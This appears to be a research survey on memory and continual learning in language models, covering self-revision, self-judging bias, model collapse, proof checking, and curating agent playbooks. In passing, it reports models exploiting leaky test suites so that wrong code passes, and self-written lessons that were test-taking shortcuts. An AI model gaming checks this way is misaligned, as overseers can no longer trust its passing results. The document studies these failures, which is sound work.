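On the maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, raising its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. If *R* is the first rate and *H* the second, revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy *q* equals *R*/(*R* + *H*), which is about 92% here. A model with the same two rates that started above 92% would lose accuracy by revising. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, though about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before the reasoning finished.

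The same arithmetic applies to a memory that the model reviews and rewrites. As the memory improves, each review has fewer errors to fix and more correct entries it could damage. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem. Over several rounds of review, models became worse at recognizing which of the answers still under correction were already correct, although they fixed more answers than they broke overall.

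### Judges that share the writer's errors

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured a version of the generation-verification gap, which is the result of the filtering formula minus *p*. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using the true answers to score both solvers and judges. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged answers from related models, and largest when it judged answers from a different model family. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. Strong solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came from themselves or a closely related model. Training the Qwen models to reason made them much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own errors.

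One explanation for part of this is that newer reasoning models often check their work while they are still answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. A second check then adds little because the first has already caught the easy mistakes. The model may therefore be a better judge than these results suggest, but that doesn't help the filter, because the remaining errors are the ones the model's own checking missed.

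Models also seem especially likely to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether six models would accept wrong answers to questions about medical images. After adjusting for differences between judges, answer writers and datasets, all six accepted their own errors more often than those of other models. This could be because the gaps in knowledge or ability that lead a model to make an error also keep it from detecting that error, or because it favors answers written in a familiar style.

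*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) suggests that having a fresh copy of the model judge the work, without the conversation that produced it, changes little. Pairs of reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, against 37–46% for pairs by different models. Two reviews by the same model with different contexts still shared about 60%. The overlap also depends on how many problems each review finds, so these figures support shared blind spots as an explanation but don't prove it.

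A judge from a different model family may still make the same mistake as the writer on some tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found some coding tasks on which three unrelated model families wrote the same characteristic wrong programs, though this was a minority pattern.

### What repeated filtering leads to

A memory system filters its notes repeatedly, so the long-run effect matters as well as the result of one pass. The closest theory is about training, where a model generates answers, a verifier selects some, and training on those answers changes the model's weights.

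*Mind the Gap* also found that when Qwen-1.5 models trained on answers they had approved themselves, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. The models' answers also became less varied. After a few rounds, a large batch of samples was less likely to contain even one correct answer, which the paper attributes to the models settling on wrong answers to some questions.

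*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in training that rewards a model for being confident or agreeing with itself. All the methods it analyzed made the model more committed to the answers the model already preferred. Scores rose and then fell, and the model's initial beliefs determined when the fall began. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

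With an outside verifier the process can go further, but only as far as the verifier's own knowledge. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved this for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to data. Let *e*ₖ be the model's estimate after *k* rounds and *c* the value at the center of the verifier's knowledge. Then, for some number ρ below 1,

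average of |*e*ₖ − *c*|² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × average of |*e*₀ − *c*|² + sampling noise

The first term on the right shrinks every round, and the noise vanishes as the number of accepted samples grows, so the estimate converges to *c*. If the verifier is biased, *c* differs from the truth, and early gains can level off or reverse.

Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image generator that began with 500 handwritten digits. A second network, trained on 60,000 real images, selected the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each round of retraining. Image quality improved quickly and then leveled off. With weaker selectors, it leveled off sooner or got worse, and with no selection it deteriorated badly.

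*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. In its model of training, wrong answers gradually die out if *a* is above *b*, meaning that the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A noisier verifier only slows this process. If *a* is below *b*, wrong answers take over. Experiments on Python tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at *a* = *b*. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports another training experiment, in which the peak test score was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of both good and bad programs, 0.869 when it misjudged 30% of each, and 0.781 at 50%, although most settings had only one run.

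The two theories make different assumptions about the verifier's mistakes. In Rad and colleagues' basic model, the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a given question. Yi and colleagues assume a verifier that is consistently biased toward particular wrong values, which is closer to a model judging its own answers.

Whether the judge repeats its mistakes also matters for a memory. In the last row of the table, the store was 31% correct after one review. If the judge's mistakes were independent from one review to the next, each further review would multiply the odds that a surviving entry is correct by 1.8 again, and the store would be 83% correct after five reviews. If the judge made the same mistakes every time, more reviews would not raise the store above 31%.

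The theorems do not apply to a frozen model with an external memory, because training changes the generator. A system can also delete a bad lesson from its memory, which is much harder after the model has been trained on it. But both approaches depend on the judge, because its verdicts determine which material accumulates.

### Can computation add information?

Underlying these results is a more general argument, that a model cannot learn from its own notes because they contain nothing new. Information theory gives it a precise form. Suppose the model produces a note *N* from its weights *W* and a task *x*, with some random sampling along the way. For any fact *T*, the data-processing inequality says that

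*I*(*T*; *N*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *W*, *x*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The note cannot reveal more about *T* than the weights and the task did.

For many tasks, though, the weights and the task already determine the answer. For example, a large number determines its own prime factors, so the inequality sets no useful limit and the only obstacle is the work of finding them. Once the model has found them, it can save them in a note and avoid repeating the work, even though no information has arrived from outside. A user's preferred date format, by contrast, doesn't follow from the task or the weights, so the model has to observe it or be told.

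Checking can also be easier than solving, as it is in the Game of 24. Results from *Mind the Gap* fit both points. Qwen-2 models answered factual trivia questions, then filtered their own answers. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, got 41.5% right, and filtering added at most 0.3 percentage points, since recognizing the right name takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's score from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on sudoku, so an easy check does not help a model that cannot carry it out. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains on logic and mathematics than on factual recall.

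These replies weaken the claim that self-filtering must fail. He and colleagues add early evidence that training based on easily checked answers keeps improving where training on the model's own confidence collapses. Models can also get better at checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* found that training small models to judge their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and that the skill extended to other models' solutions. But that training changes the weights, so it has to happen before the model is frozen.

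### Proof checkers and program tests

The case for outside information is strongest when a program can check the work without error, as a short program can for a sudoku grid. Such a filter never accepts wrong work, so *b* is zero and the formula gives a store that is 100% correct, whatever the value of *p*. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fill its memory slowly, but only with correct work.

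Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. In the language Lean, a proof is code, and a small trusted program checks that every step follows. LeanMarathon, a system covered in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), translates published mathematics into Lean. In three runs that its developers call autonomous, it produced checked proofs of seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. None of the finished files contained "sorry", the keyword that lets Lean accept a gap in a proof.

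A collection of such files can serve as an external memory. Each entry pairs a statement with a proof that has passed the checker, and later proofs can use the statement by name. Lean checks those later proofs too, a protection the booking agent lacked, so retrieving an irrelevant lemma wastes some of the model's context but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

Formal checking now works on research problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems attempted 68 open Erdős problems with a budget of $300 each, and Lean-style formal verification confirmed every solution they found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates. By contrast, when an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures in ordinary language, human experts had to evaluate its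 output. They counted 13 conjectures as addressed, including eight for which the system had found an existing solution. These projects show that the filter is reliable, but they do not measure how much a store of checked lemmas helps on later problems.

Lean checks only the statement it is given, so if the translation misstates the original problem, Lean certifies a different theorem. A correct lemma may also be useless, which Lean can't detect.

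Program tests are less exact because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, gaps in a weak set of tests let through 8.82% of attempts, and close to half of these were genuinely wrong code. The wrong code did not become more common during training, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts when tests still separate good from bad on average. But a memory that stored those programs would still contain wrong code marked as passing.

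Even a perfect test of the answer can pass bad reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that if the aim is valid reasoning, it is an error to accept a correct answer reached through flawed steps. This matters more for a memory than for a single answer, because the model writes its lessons from the steps. In the Lisbon delivery, the booking was right and would have passed any test, but the lesson "add one hour" was wrong.

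### A stronger model as curator

Most lessons have no exact checker, but a stronger model can curate them and supply corrections that the weaker model could not produce.

Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, built a memory of this kind for three older or smaller models. The base model answers each training question several times, and the system marks the results against an answer key. If at least one answer is correct, the system stores a correct example. If all are wrong, GPT-5-mini explains the mistake, writes out corrected reasoning and draws a general principle from it. The system discards wrong corrections. GPT-5-mini then shortens the failed attempt to make the error stand out, and the system stores the attempt with its correction.

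On a new question, the base model retrieves similar entries. It can read them before it answers, or it can answer first, use them to check its answer, and start again if it finds a fault. Over nine benchmarks, reading the entries first raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 64.2% to 68.2%. Adding the self-check left it at 68.1%, so the teacher's notes accounted for the whole gain for that model. GPT-3.5 did benefit from the check. It scored 61.2% with ordinary worked examples, 66.0% with the notes, and 69.9% with the notes and the check.

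Li and colleagues also tested different teachers. Their GPT-5-mini scores in that test are identical to those from runs in which the answer key decided which answers the model should redo, so the other teachers' scores probably also come from runs that used the key. Comparing the runs separates the teacher's contribution from the key's. All figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Who wrote the notes | Who chose the answers to redo | GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | Bamboogle (multi-step facts) | Coin Flip (tracking a coin) |
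|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | No second attempt | 31.8 | 51.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama itself | 34.8 | 52.0 | 77.8 |
| Llama itself | Answer key | 39.0 | 60.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Answer key | 41.0 | 63.0 | 85.8 |

When selection used the answer key, Llama's own notes scored within two or three points of GPT-5-mini's on the first two tests and about 11 points lower on Coin Flip. Replacing the key with Llama's own judgement lowered scores by 6 to 11 points on every test, even with GPT-5-mini's notes. Correct verdicts therefore helped at least as much as a stronger teacher on two of the three tests. Llama's notes do not count as self-filtered either, because its training attempts had already been marked against the answer key.

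A teacher can also pass on its own misconceptions, and it has to know more than the model it teaches. *Mind the Gap* notes that a frontier model has no stronger model to learn from.

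## The case that notes in a frozen model are not learning

A third position holds that a frozen model can use the information in notes only through concepts its weights already contain. Supporters and critics of self-filtering both assume instead that correct lessons will help the model that reads them. In the warehouse example, "The booking tool runs on Berlin time" helped because the model's training had already taught it about time zones. The same note would have been useless to a model that lacked the concept, and no filter could have fixed that, because the note was correct.

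### A textbook for an unknown science

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a frozen model with notes is not learning. One of his examples of real learning is AlphaZero, a program that began with random moves and became an expert by playing against itself. As it played, an update rule permanently changed its weights. It gained new ways of understanding the game as well as a record of past games, and its later learning built on its earlier learning. Byrnes says a person changes in the same way over twenty years in a career, and that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those years.

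Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook on a science unlike anything in a model's training data into the model's context, without changing the weights. He predicts that the model could not understand, criticize and extend the field.

In a more concrete version, a model is trained on data that contains no linear algebra and is then given textbooks on it. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning, so a reader has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication first. A student who has never studied matrices cannot follow a page from the middle of the book, but after weeks of study her brain has changed and the page makes sense. The model's weights, however, stay the same from the first page to the last.

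A language model computes each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones below. If understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices, those steps have to happen in order. A longer context gives the layers more text to process in parallel without adding layers.

A model can also write out its reasoning, which allows up to *L* × *T* sequential steps for *L* layers and *T* tokens. But only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the model has to interpret its notes again on every pass. In Byrnes's view, the notes are just a few more pages of a textbook that the model cannot understand.

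He argues that training a model to imitate a learner would not remove the limit either. A model trained on records of a game-playing program could copy the program's play at any recorded stage. But to continue the improvement, the model would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what the program achieved by changing its weights over millions of steps.

Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a small number of weight updates within their context, perhaps as much as a person learns in a minute. He does not conclude that language models are unintelligent or can never become superintelligent. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and his supporting evidence is indirect. He notes, for example, that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models are more likely to fail in private codebases with many interdependent quirks.

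Users often make the weaker complaint that a model correctly explains why its approach is failing and then tries the same thing again. A booking agent might write "convert the customer's local time first" and then enter the Lisbon time unchanged. The agent has the concepts it needs but doesn't act on the advice. A reminder at the right step, a program that rejects unconverted times, or training in how to use notes might fix the problem. None of these would help a model that cannot understand the advice, and neither would a perfect filter, because the model still couldn't use the true, well-written notes that passed through it.

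Critics reply that a frozen model can interpret a new concept if the explanation is good enough. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can describe one in terms it already knows, such as a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Its early layers can then interpret that description quickly on later passes, and training could reward the model for writing such descriptions. Byrnes answers that good textbooks already contain such descriptions. The disagreement depends on how many new concepts, each defined in terms of the one before, a model can handle through text alone. That number could be measured and may differ between models.

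### Notes as a practical substitute

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay from early 2026, accepts that notes don't make a model more intelligent but argues that for most practical purposes they can replace weight updates. After each task, the model writes short memories, such as a company's preference for German, that stay in the context permanently. It also writes detailed documentation to files that it opens when needed.

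The essay attributes the weak results so far to the difficulty of writing good notes. The model has to identify which of its information a fresh copy would lack, then predict how that copy will respond to the notes. The essay sketches an untested way to train this skill directly. A model would complete a task and write notes, and fresh copies would then use them on other tasks, most of them similar to the first and some unrelated. The reward would combine all the scores and subtract a penalty for long notes. This training requires a source of scores, so the model might need outside supervision before it could manage its notes alone.

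A rough calculation shows how long such a system could run. If the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, 500,000 remain for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, the space lasts

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then, the essay suggests, the company will have released a better model, which can take over the notes and compress them. Gains in intelligence come from these new releases, so the proposal also relies on weight training, which the company does between versions.

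One commenter objected that models can learn the rules of chess from their context but cannot learn to play like the best humans that way. The commenter argued that some skills cannot be written down as notes, and that a specialized new theory may require such skills. The essay's author replied that Claude can play a made-up game after reading its rules and some examples, and that if it recorded its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh copy would start at a higher level. The reply makes some improvement plausible, but it does not show that the improvement would continue to expert level.

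Byrnes and the essay differ over how much useful work requires concepts that the model's training did not provide. This is a smaller disagreement than their conclusions suggest. Byrnes does not deny that a database can supply a user's preferences, nor does the essay claim that notes could replace a scientific education.

### Domains absent from training

If Byrnes is right, a frozen model working in a new domain will handle isolated facts and small variations on examples, but fail as the new concepts build on one another. Better notes should help little, while training on the same material should help a lot. The essay predicts instead that a model with the right documents can do most ordinary work in the domain, and that its results will improve as models learn to write and read notes.

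*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge supplied in the context. Experts invented that knowledge, altered real material or drew on obscure sources. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model must decide cases under it. The experts also wrote about 17 criteria per task for judging the answers.

Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the context, the solve rate was below 1%, so nearly all of the success came from material the models had just read. This suggests that a frozen model can make some use of unfamiliar knowledge. But the models failed most tasks, and they did worst, at 11.8%, on the category of tasks that required finding laws in experimental data or reasoning about simulated environments.

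The failures do not clearly support Byrnes either. Dou and colleagues attribute many of them to models ignoring what the context said, which is closer to the weaker complaint about unused advice. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 95.5% of the specification items it examined could be traced to the task or context, mostly to explicit statements, so the models had the information. It also reports that rearranging this information with twelve existing methods brought only limited gains on the benchmark over giving the model the full context. Neither result shows whether the models failed to understand the material or failed to use it.

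Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report the closest thing to Byrnes's experiment in *Introducing talkie*. They trained models only on text from before 1931, before digital computers existed, and then asked them to write Python programs. Each model saw a few example programs in its context and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which includes code, though they improved slowly as they got larger.

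All of the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. In one problem, the context included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse function.

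This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but other explanations also fit. The models were small by current standards, and faulty scans of old books had damaged much of their training text. They were also given example programs rather than a textbook that explained programming. A stronger test would remove one field from a capable model's training data, then give one copy a textbook on that field in its context and train another copy on the same book. Both copies would then be tested on questions that the book does not answer. If Byrnes is right, the trained copy's lead should grow as the questions depend on longer chains of new concepts.

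### Training the model on its filtered experience

If the obstacle is that the model is frozen, a system can train the model on its filtered notes. The usual danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that reduces it. The model first answers with a demonstration in its context, and training then moves the answers it gives without the demonstration toward those. A model trained this way on three skills in turn kept all three, whereas ordinary training on examples quickly weakened the earlier ones.

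Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Memory Distillation*, used the same idea to move a whole memory into the weights. Their method, PMD, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem eight times. An answer key marks science questions, and unit tests mark programs.
2. The same model turns successes into strategies and failures into lessons, comparing the two where it has both. From time to time, it also merges lessons from related problems into more general ones.
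3. A copy of the model, the teacher, receives the problem together with the relevant memory, any feedback from the checker and, where one exists, a correct earlier solution. The student sees only the problem.
4. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's. The updated model then produces new attempts, which update the memory.

If *x* is the problem, *y* the student's answer, *m* the memory and *g* the feedback and earlier solution, training reduces

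Σ KL( π( · | *x*, *y* so far ) ‖ π( · | *x*, *m*, *g*, *y* so far ) )

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the sum covers every token of the answer. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update. After training, the student works without any memory.

The filter needed human-written rules as well as correct verdicts. In early runs on biology questions, about 39% of the extracted lessons were shortcuts, such as general test-taking tricks or references to answer letters. The share fell to about 3% after Liu and colleagues wrote rules against them.

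They also tested versions with parts of the method removed. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

| Version | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no memory | 47.9 | 27.1 |
| Frozen model with a growing memory | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Model trained with a memory that never changes | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| Model trained on immediate feedback, no stored lessons | 74.4 | 47.9 |
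| PMD, model and memory both updated | 77.2 | 51.7 |

The frozen model gained 6.1 points on science and 8.8 on programming from its memory. Full PMD gained 29.3 and 24.6, so updating the weights was far more effective. Most of that gain came without a lasting memory, since training on immediate feedback alone gave 26.5 and 20.8. Stored lessons added the other 2.8 and 3.8.

Liu and colleagues write that memory with a frozen model "barely improves performance", but their own results suggest that it can help more than that. The frozen model's science score rose to 57.2 when it retrieved three general lessons at a time and could also see earlier attempts and problem-specific lessons, and to 58.3 without the general lessons. In another test, a 4-billion-parameter model with a memory did better than an 8-billion-parameter model without one. Training the weights produced larger gains from the same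 kind of feedback, but because the subjects were familiar, the experiment does not show that a frozen model is unable to learn a new field from notes.

### Learned vectors instead of written lessons

PMD needs an answer key or tests. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi tried to do without either, and without changing the main model. They store each experience as 20 trained vectors, which people cannot read as text. The system places these vectors in front of a question as if they were extra tokens. Each set of vectors contains about 0.001% as many numbers as the model has weights.

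To create a memory, the system starts with the vectors that represent the question's words. The model answers the question eight times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it does not. Training then compares each reward with the group's average. If five of the eight answers agree, the average is 0.625, so those five rewards are 0.375 above it and the other three are 0.625 below. Ten small updates adjust the vectors to make the most common answer more likely. If all eight agree, every reward equals the average, so the rewards provide no training signal. Like other filters based on agreement, the method misses any mistake the model makes every time.

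The model answers each new question twice, once without memory and once with the most similar stored memory. If the answers differ, a separately trained reward model chooses between them, so the final answer depends on outside judgement even though the memories come from self-judgement.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two rows for learned vectors differ in how the most similar memory is found, and dashes mark unreported results.

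| Setup | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, AMC23 | Llama, AIME24 | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, AMC23 | Qwen, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.0 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| ReasoningBank's written lessons | 42.7 | 24.2 | 3.3 | – | 37.5 | 6.7 |
| Learned vectors, matched by wording | 51.4 | 26.0 | 6.7 | 72.5 | 56.0 | 12.0 |
| Learned vectors, matched by internal activity | 50.7 | 23.3 | 7.8 | 72.6 | 62.5 | 13.0 |
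| Two answers without memory, outside judge chooses | – | 25.0 | 4.2 | – | 57.0 | 16.0 |

Written lessons helped Llama on one test but lowered Qwen's AMC23 score by 12.5 points. Learned vectors scored higher than the empty memory in every case, but the last row shows that the outside judge accounts for part of this gain. On AIME24, Qwen did better with the judge and no memory than with either version of the learned vectors. AMC23 and AIME24 have only 40 and 30 questions, so many of these gaps amount to one or two answers. The gains of about 5 to 6 points on MATH500, which has 500 questions, are harder to attribute to chance, but Dorovatas and colleagues did not report the judge-only comparison for that test.

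The outside judge was needed because memories can mislead the model. On AMC23, when one of the five best memories changed whether an answer was correct, it turned a right answer into a wrong one about a fifth of the time. Training the vectors doesn't make an experience correct, though it may make the experience easier for the model to use.

### Which changes a playbook can handle

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model over a sequence of changes. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, leave the weights unchanged and carry text forward. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. Most of the others train weights. All the tests below supplied correctness information from outside. Except where noted, they used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off.

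| Kind of change | Source of correctness | Text carried forward | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects: tool use, then finance, then biology | Labeled examples | GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | The updated facts | GEPA learned the most changed facts but got worse on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning improved on changed facts without a matching loss on the rest |
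| Slow drift in company filings | Later share prices | ACE fitted past years but failed on future ones | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, from about 50% |
| Chains of actions in an email app | A program that reads the app's state | ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains | Training on a stronger agent's successes raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 0% to 40.0% |

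Text worked best when the useful experience was a specific fact or procedure. GEPA could write a changed fact directly into the instructions. Self-distillation makes it hard to change what the model already believes, so it taught the new facts poorly and damaged the model's knowledge of some unchanged ones.

Text did worst on the company filings, where the task was to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in the following 30 days. A single filing is weak evidence of that, so the model had to combine evidence from many. GEPA produced general advice about financial analysis that did not help in later years. Reinforcement learning also got worse on this task, so changing the weights was not enough by itself.

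The Wikipedia result also shows how a filter can approve harmful edits even when its verdicts are correct. GEPA's filter tested each new version of the instructions only on changed facts, so it could not detect when an edit made the model worse on unchanged facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA's score on changed facts reached 0.24 by the last stage, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

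Some of the forgetting may come from the test's design. Each method kept one set of instructions or one playbook across all the subjects, whereas a deployed system could keep a separate playbook for finance and retrieve it for finance questions. Newer models may also use their notes better than Qwen3-8B does. Separate playbooks or a newer model would not obviously help with the filings, where the difficulty was finding a pattern worth writing down.

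## Whether a model can tell its good lessons from its bad ones

A playbook that helps overall can still contain lessons that lower the score, and a filter should find and remove them. Judging a lesson requires comparing the results of attempts that used it with how the same tasks would have gone without it. The model's own episodes rarely provide that comparison, because the lesson was already in the context when the model attempted the tasks.

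Pham and colleagues tested whether self-written playbooks help and whether the models that wrote them can pick out the bad lessons. They used ACE, which adds lessons one by one and has the model tag them, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as a whole. They ran three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on AppWorld, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) and WebShop (finding and buying a described product). In each run, a single model filled every role, with its reasoning mode off.

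While writing its playbooks, Dynamic Cheatsheet judged its own attempts without outside feedback, whereas ACE received an outcome signal throughout. This signal was the purchase score on WebShop, success or failure on ALFWorld, and, on AppWorld, either a pass or fail for the whole task or the result of every test. ACE had eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, counting the two kinds of AppWorld feedback separately, and Dynamic Cheatsheet had eight. In each combination, the system wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks, with the tasks in a different order each time.

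Two scores for the same playbook differed by up to 5 points, so Pham and colleagues call a playbook harmful only if it scores more than 5 points below the no-memory baseline.

### The same procedure writes helpful and harmful playbooks

The first playbook helped in five of the eleven ACE settings, made no clear difference in two and was harmful in four. On ALFWorld, the first playbook raised Qwen 27B's success rate from 74.9 to 97.5. On AppWorld with pass or fail feedback, all three of Qwen 27B's playbooks were harmful, and the worst cut its score from 78.4 to 8.7.

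The table shows the six ACE settings in which at least one playbook was harmful.

| Model, benchmark and feedback | No playbook | First playbook | Second playbook | Third playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 78.4 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, every test | 78.4 | 82.5 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 19.8 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, every test | 19.8 | 40.3 | 17.3 | 9.5 |
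| Qwen 9B, WebShop | 43.8 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 31B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 70.6 | 15.9 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Across all eleven settings, 14 of the 33 playbooks were harmful. In the second row, the Qwen runs differed only in the order of the training tasks and in random sampling, yet one playbook scored slightly above the baseline and another lost 48 points. In the third row, the second playbook doubled the baseline score while the other two were harmful. Dynamic Cheatsheet also varied with Qwen 9B on WebShop, where one playbook gained 13.2 points over an empty memory and another lost 14.0. A good score from one playbook is therefore weak evidence that the same system's next playbook will be good.

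### A harmful rule with 123 helpful tags

The lesson about always giving a concrete answer, mentioned earlier, came from one of Qwen 27B's harmful AppWorld playbooks. It concerned complete_task, the function an agent calls to end every AppWorld task, optionally with an answer. When a task only requires an action, such as removing songs from a library, the answer should be empty.

When Pham and colleagues included the block of lessons containing this rule, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that called for no answer, compared with 37.5% when they left the block out. These answers failed one of the benchmark's checks, and the overall success rate was 25.0% with the block and 53.9% without it.

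ACE's reflector, the role that reviews each attempt, tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with this call, so the rule applied to every episode, and the reflector's input showed the agent following it. That input included whether each task had passed but not which check had failed, so nothing in it linked the failures to the rule. When given the individual test results, the reflector wrote no such rule. Even with those results, ACE was not safe, as the second and fourth rows of the table show.

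Pham and colleagues then used the tags to filter the four harmful first playbooks, keeping the lessons with the largest share of helpful tags, up to 40% of the original length. Three of the four were still harmful after filtering. Over 81 blocks of lessons, the rank correlation between a block's helpful tags and its measured effect was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order.

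Qwen 9B did tag many of its harmful rules correctly. One harmful block on AppWorld collected 920 harmful tags and 271 helpful ones. Another on WebShop, where the harmful rules made the agent recheck or abandon products it should have bought, collected 586 harmful tags and 133 helpful ones. Pham and colleagues also tried eight methods of pruning by tags and kept whichever scored best on the evaluation tasks. This raised Qwen 9B's first AppWorld playbook from 13.5 to 41.3, well above its baseline of 19.8. But choosing the method required the true scores, and for Qwen 27B even the best of the eight reached only 25.6, against 78.4 with no playbook.

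### Randomized Block Curation

Pham and colleagues propose using a randomized experiment to measure the effects of lessons, as a clinical trial does for a drug. Their method, Randomized Block Curation, begins after the playbook is written.

A single lesson rarely changes the success rate enough to measure, so the method first groups lessons on similar topics into eight blocks. The agent then works through practice tasks. Before each one, the program flips a virtual coin for every block to decide whether to put it in the context. If *y* is the agent's score on a task, the estimated effect of a block is

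*E*[*y* | block in] − *E*[*y* | block out]

The coin flips don't depend on the task or on each other, so the episodes with and without a block differ, on average, only in that block. For the block containing the complete_task rule, the raw difference is 25.0 − 53.9 = −28.9 points. The estimate is −31.8 points in a regression that also accounts for each task's difficulty and the presence of the other blocks.

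Each episode provides evidence about all eight blocks. The variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/*n*, where *n* is the number of episodes and σ² is the variance of scores within a task, which can't exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 684 practice episodes that Pham and colleagues ran for each AppWorld playbook, the standard error is at most 3.8 points. Removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many episodes to reach the same precision. Lessons aren't tested singly because, at the maximum variance, it would take about 40,000 episodes for a one-point effect to equal two standard errors.

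A block's effect can depend on which other blocks are present. If a block adds 10 points only when a second block is present, its estimated effect is 5 points, because the second block is present half the time. The estimates are therefore averages, and the blocks with the highest individual estimates may not make the best playbook together.

The method discards every block with an estimated effect of zero or less. It adds the rest, from most to least helpful, until the playbook reaches 40% of its original length. If no block has a positive estimated effect, the curated playbook is empty.

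Pham and colleagues do this for three playbooks in each setting. They then compare the three curated versions, the three originals and an empty memory in a last round of fresh practice episodes, and give the agent whichever scores best, even if that is the empty memory.

| What the agent receives | Average score over 19 settings |
|---|---|
| Lessons chosen by the system's own judgement | 53.8 |
| Lessons most similar to the task | 53.8 |
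| Lessons chosen at random | 53.9 |
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| The whole playbook | 55.5 |
| The best of three whole playbooks or none, chosen on practice tasks | 66.4 |
| Randomized Block Curation | 66.9 |

Lessons that the systems chose for themselves did no better on average than lessons chosen at random. The table also shows that most of the improvement came from writing three playbooks, measuring each one, and allowing the option of using none. Sorting the blocks added only half a point on average.

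Sorting good lessons from bad mattered more for playbooks that had grown long. When ACE went over its training tasks up to ten times, Qwen 27B's whole playbooks on AppWorld averaged 46.6 with full test feedback, compared with 78.4 with no playbook. A method that chose among whole playbooks could only go back to using no playbook, but Randomized Block Curation found helpful blocks inside the harmful playbooks and reached 84.9.

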